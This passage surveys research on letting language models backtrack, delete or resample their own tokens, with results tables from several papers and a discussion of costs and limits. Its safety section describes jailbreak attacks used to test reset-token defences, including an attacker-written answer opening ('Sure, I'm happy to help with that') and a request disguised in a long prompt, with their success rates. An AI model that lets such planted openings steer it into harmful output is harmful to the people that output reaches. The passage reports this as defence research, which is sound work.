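Adding the backspace under the ordinary loss made no difference beyond the error margins of 0.02 to 0.03. The comparison doesn't include a model with the new objective but no backspace, so the improvement may come largely from the objective. MAUVE also doesn't measure whether the text is true.

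### Going back one step of reasoning

The method in *Step Back to Leap Forward* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) deletes a whole step at a time. The paper uses Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to reach a target. With 2, 4, 6 and 10 and a target of 32, one solution is 10 − 6 = 4, then 4 × 4 = 16, then 16 × 2 = 32. Starting with 2 + 4 = 6 fails because no combination of the remaining numbers, 6, 6 and 10, makes 32.

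Half of the 500,000 training examples were correct solutions. The other half contained the start of a solution, a wrong step and a backtrack token. The loss excluded the wrong step, so the model learned to recognize wrong steps without learning to produce them.

To solve a puzzle, the program samples N continuations and keeps those without a backtrack token as candidates. It rolls some of the others back one step and samples again from there. It can repeat this b times, then returns the candidate with the highest average token probability. These are the results for two small Llama 3.2 models on targets that had appeared in training with other numbers.

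| Method | 1B model | 3B model |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on correct solutions only, greedy decoding | 28.6% | 34.0% |
| Backtrack token, N = 8, no rollback | 66.7% | 58.8% |
| Backtrack token, N = 8, one rollback | 67.6% | 61.1% |
| Backtrack token, N = 32, no rollback | 70.7% | 60.2% |
| Backtrack token, N = 32, one rollback | 73.5% | 64.1% |

Most of the improvement came without any rollback, from sampling many attempts and discarding those the model itself had flagged with the backtrack token. Going back a step added 1 to 4 points, some of which may come from the additional samples. Further rollbacks added little, and Yang and colleagues found that the new attempts became much less varied.

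### A separate checker

Botta, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation*, leave the model unchanged and let a small classifier, the verifier, decide when to delete. The procedure has two settings, a quota Q of allowed deletions and a stride B:

1. The decoder samples the next token.
2. The verifier estimates whether the text so far can still lead to a valid result.
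3. If the verifier rejects the text and some of the quota is left, the program deletes the last B tokens.
4. The decoder fills those B positions again, this time with the most probable token at each, and then returns to ordinary sampling.

Checking each token as it is generated can take far fewer network calls than checking only complete texts. Suppose a model writes 20 random binary digits, and only a row of 20 zeros is valid. A program that checks only complete texts needs, on average, about a million attempts (2²⁰) of 20 tokens each, or 21 million calls to the network. If it can check each digit and redraw the wrong ones, it needs an average of two calls per digit, or 40 in total. The example assumes a perfect verifier, which nobody has for many tasks.

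Botta and colleagues first tested the method on a small model they had trained to write balanced brackets, such as "[()]". They collected prefixes where the model had made a mistake and forced it to delete some tokens there before continuing.

| Tokens deleted | Valid completions |
|---|---|
| 0 | 33.1% |
| 1 | 36.6% |
| 2 | 43.8% |
| 4 | 59.1% |
| 8 | 79.0% |

Deleting a single token barely helped, because the text before it had already made the mistake likely, as in the "matrix_" example from AdapTrack.

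They then had CodeLlama (7B) write test cases for a simple Python function. They requested 800 test cases per run and scored each run by the share that were both correct and distinct.

| Decoding | Score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Top-p sampling, no deletion | 66.0% | 4.2 |
| Deletion at random | 66.3% | 2.7 |
| Deletion by the trained verifier | 71.4% | 1.1 |
| Deletion by a perfect checker | 71.9% | 2.2 |

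Random deletion had almost no effect, so any improvement depends on deleting in the right places. The verifier beat ordinary sampling by about 5 points, which is only slightly larger than the uncertainty in that difference over five runs. Botta and colleagues' method also produced more good test cases than the alternatives for a given number of network calls.

The perfect checker was hardly better than the trained one, so the remaining errors came mostly from CodeLlama. Raising the stride from 4 to 10 lowered the score to 62.2%. Botta and colleagues suspect that each unnecessary deletion gives the model another chance to make a mistake.

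### Deleting for the user only

For safety, it may be enough to keep harmful text from reaching the user. In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) trained models to write a reset token when an answer turns harmful, and then to start over. The user sees only what follows the reset, but the abandoned text stays in the context, where it can help the model write a safer answer.

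Training had two stages. The first used examples made up of a harmful beginning, a reset and a safe answer, and the loss again left out the harmful beginning. The second was preference tuning, which trained the model to favor responses of this form over complete harmful answers. To discourage needless resets, it also trained the model to favor a safe answer over one that began safely, reset and then became harmful.

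Most of the effect came from the second stage. On 1,033 harmful prompts, Llama 3 (8B) used the reset in 0.2% of its answers after the first stage and in 49.9% after the second. After the second stage, 1.5% of its answers were unsafe, compared with 5.2% for a model with the same training data but no reset. Since the comparison model rarely gave unsafe answers, a reset in half of all answers suggests many false alarms, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that these occur. On ordinary prompts, the models almost never reset.

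Resets helped most when an attacker wrote the beginning of the answer, such as "Sure, I'm happy to help with that". This attack succeeded 85.0% of the time against the comparison model and 2.6% against the model with resets. Another attack, which disguises the request in a long prompt, still succeeded 37% of the time.

A reset discards everything, including pages of good text before one bad sentence. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (Sel, Keshava and colleagues, 2026) therefore has the model specify how many tokens to remove. The model produces one token for the kind of violation and another that means "backtrack by X". A program then removes the last X tokens from the text the user sees, but doesn't roll back the cache.

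The model was first trained on safe answers with harmful passages inserted, so the right number of tokens to delete was always known. It was then trained with reinforcement learning, with a second language model as the critic.

| What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Writes a safe answer without backtracking | +1 |
| Writes a violation and leaves it in | −1 |
| Removes a violation and continues well | +1 |
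| Removes a violation but continues badly | −0.2 |
| Removes text that was harmless | −0.5 |

These rewards determine how probable a violation must be before the model should delete a passage. Let v be the chance that the passage is a violation, and assume that the model always continues well after deleting a violation and writes nothing else harmful. Deleting then earns v − 0.5(1 − v) on average, and not deleting earns (1 − v) − v. Deleting is better when v is above 3/7, or about 43%. Since a deleted violation earns as much as an answer that never contained one, the rewards don't directly penalize writing harmful text and then deleting it.

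Harmful requests from the LMSYS collection of chats succeeded 24% of the time with the ordinary model and 1% with the trained one. When Sel and colleagues blocked the backtracking tokens in the trained model, the success rate rose to 18%. This is the clearest evidence in this section that deletion itself can produce most of an improvement. Scores on general knowledge and mathematics hardly changed.

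### Choosing a token again with hindsight

The next token often makes the previous one easier to guess. After "She flew to New", many words are possible, but if the word after the gap is "City", the missing one is probably "York". Gat, Shaul and colleagues (2025), in *Corrector Sampling in Language Models*, use this in a method called Resample-Previous-Tokens. In its simplest form, it works on two neighbouring tokens:

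1. The decoder draws the first token from the prefix, as usual.
2. It draws the second token from the prefix and the first token.
3. It chooses the first token again, using the prefix and the second token.
4. It draws the second token again, using the prefix and the new first token.

The decoder can repeat the last two steps k times. In the main experiments, the decoder chose the most probable token in step 3 and replaced the old token only if the new token's probability was above a threshold, such as 90%.

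An ordinary model can't do step 3, because it has learned to predict only from left to right. Gat and colleagues changed the last 10% of training for a model with 8 billion parameters. In half of the texts, they moved about 2% of the tokens two places later and marked the positions to show which token to predict. This taught the model to fill a gap using the words on both sides.

If the network's predictions were perfect and the decoder sampled at every step, resampling would achieve nothing. Starting from a correctly drawn pair, steps 3 and 4 produce another pair with exactly the same probabilities, so "Sydney" would come up as often as before. The method can help because the predictions contain errors, and predictions with hindsight contain smaller ones. Gat and colleagues compare upper bounds on the total error with and without resampling:

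ratio = κ × (e_back + e_next) / (e_first + e_next)

Here e_first is the error in predicting the first token from the prefix alone, e_back is the error in predicting it when the second token is also known, and e_next is the error in predicting the second token. The number κ is at least 1, and it is larger when the influence of the starting pair fades more slowly over the repeated steps. If e_first and e_next are both 0.10 and e_back is 0.04, the ratio is 0.84 for κ = 1.2, so resampling has the smaller bound. For κ = 1.5 the ratio is 1.05, so ordinary sampling has the smaller bound.

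The paper reports a relative improvement of about 10% on reasoning and coding. The table shows scores on its nine benchmarks, with the average in the last column.

| Training and sampling | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Java | C# | PHP | Average of all nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training and sampling | 35.2 | 37.9 | 17.7 | 28.5 | 28.3 |
| New training, ordinary sampling | 35.5 | 38.3 | 22.8 | 26.1 | 29.8 |
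| New training, one round of resampling | 37.5 | 41.1 | 22.2 | 25.5 | 30.4 |

About 70% of the average improvement was present before any resampling, so it came from the new training and not from replacing tokens. The relative figure also depends heavily on a few low scores. On C#, the ordinary model scored 22.8 before the last tenth of its training and 17.7 after it, so the apparent gain of 25% there mostly reflects the ordinary model's decline. Resampling seems to have helped mainly with school mathematics and Java, and it requires two more predictions per round.

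### Diffusion models and remasking

A masked diffusion model starts with a row of blanks, called masks, and doesn't fill them in from left to right. It predicts a token for every blank from whatever text is already visible on either side. The sampler fills in some of the blanks, often those with the most confident predictions, and the model then predicts the rest again. Developers train the model by hiding random tokens in real texts and having it restore them.

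Filling positions in any order doesn't by itself let the model correct mistakes, because the basic sampler never changes a token it has filled in. The problem can be worse than in an autoregressive model, since the sampler often fills several blanks at once. Suppose two blanks should contain "New York" or "Los Angeles", each with 50% probability. The network gives "New" and "Los" 50% each for the first blank, and "York" and "Angeles" 50% each for the second. If the sampler fills both blanks in the same step, it draws the words independently, and half the time the result is "New Angeles" or "Los York".

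Remasking solves this by turning a filled position back into a blank. If the sampler masks "Angeles" in "New Angeles", the network now conditions on "New" and predicts "York". Gat and colleagues note that diffusion models often use remasking, but it doesn't carry over directly to autoregressive language models. In a diffusion model, every position can depend on every other, so changing one token can affect every prediction, and the simple cache of an autoregressive model no longer works.

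Remasking still needs a rule for choosing which tokens to mask. A rule that picks the tokens with the lowest probability would mask "New Angeles" but not a popular misconception.

### Why confident errors survive

The same weakness affects any method that relies on the model's own uncertainty. In *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse*, Wang, An and colleagues (2026) use uncertainty to decide what to erase during reinforcement learning. Their program divides an answer into segments and measures the entropy of the next-token distributions in each, including its peaks and sudden changes. If the total is too high compared with other answers to the same question, the program erases the segment and resamples it from the same prefix.

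With this training, Qwen3-4B solved an average of 43.3% of the problems in AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, over 32 attempts. The best of four other training methods reached 38.2%. Erasing uncertain segments may help a model learn mathematics, but uncertainty is a poor test of whether a statement is true. This table applies an entropy threshold of 0.5 to single words from earlier examples and to a misconception to which a model assigns 95% probability.

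| Word drawn | Its probability | Entropy | Erased? | Right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Canberra", as Australia's capital | 66.5% | 0.83 | Yes | Yes |
| "Sydney", as Australia's capital | 24.5% | 0.83 | Yes | No |
| "Tube", as Londoners' transport | 50% | 0.69 | Yes | Yes |
| A misconception | 95% | 0.20 | No | No |

Entropy is a property of the whole distribution, so it is the same whichever word the decoder draws. A program that erased single words because of high entropy would erase a correct "Canberra" as readily as an incorrect "Sydney", which wouldn't make the final answer more accurate. Wang and colleagues measure entropy over whole segments, which could work better because a wrong word may make the words after it less predictable.

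The probability of the drawn word is more specific. A program that deleted every word with a probability below 30% would remove "Sydney" and keep "Canberra". But a decoder that never draws such words would have the same effect and be simpler. Neither would exclude the misconception, which has a probability of 95%.

A learned signal can catch a confident error if the training examples taught the model to recognize that kind of error. Harmful text is fairly easy to recognize once the model has generated it. Zhang and colleagues warn that hallucinations and reasoning errors could be harder to recognize. When a model judges a false date it has written, it has the same gaps in its knowledge as when it wrote the date.

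A checker with its own source of information, such as a compiler or a database, doesn't depend on the model's confidence. The verifier that Botta and colleagues trained is less independent, because it reads the activations of the model it checks. It resembles the probes described earlier and learns from labelled errors.

Even a perfect checker often can't remove a misconception that the model samples with 95% probability. With a limit of four deletions, the program still ends with the misconception 77% of the time, because that is the chance that all five samples contain it (0.95⁵).

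### What deletion costs

Without a limit, a program could keep deleting forever, so most of these methods set one. Botta and colleagues use a quota, and Zhang and colleagues design for a single reset. Wang and colleagues make erasure harder with every attempt, and after a fixed number of attempts they accept whatever the model has written.

The computation used to generate deleted tokens is wasted. On harmful prompts, resets delayed the first word the user could keep by about a second and reduced the output of useful tokens by about 12%. Zhang and colleagues avoided most of this delay and lost output, while keeping safety similar, by slightly lowering the reset token's score.

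Deletion also changes how often valid answers appear relative to one another. Botta and colleagues prove that checking and redrawing one token at a time can make some valid texts too common, as constrained decoding does.

Deletion also affects measurements of confidence. With the backspace in the earlier example, "Canberra" made up 90.4% of the answers, although the network had assigned it a probability of 66.5%. A researcher who estimated confidence by sampling repeatedly and counting the answers would be measuring the model and its deletions together, and adding deletion could make a well-calibrated model poorly calibrated.

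Sel and colleagues hold the newest tokens in a small buffer, where text can be deleted before the user reads it. Hiding a 100-token passage completely requires a buffer of at least 100 tokens, which delays the text by two seconds at 50 tokens per second.

All these experiments used models with at most 9 billion parameters, and the papers present their methods as research, not as product features. Deployed reasoning models correct themselves by writing more text, which needs no change to the decoder.
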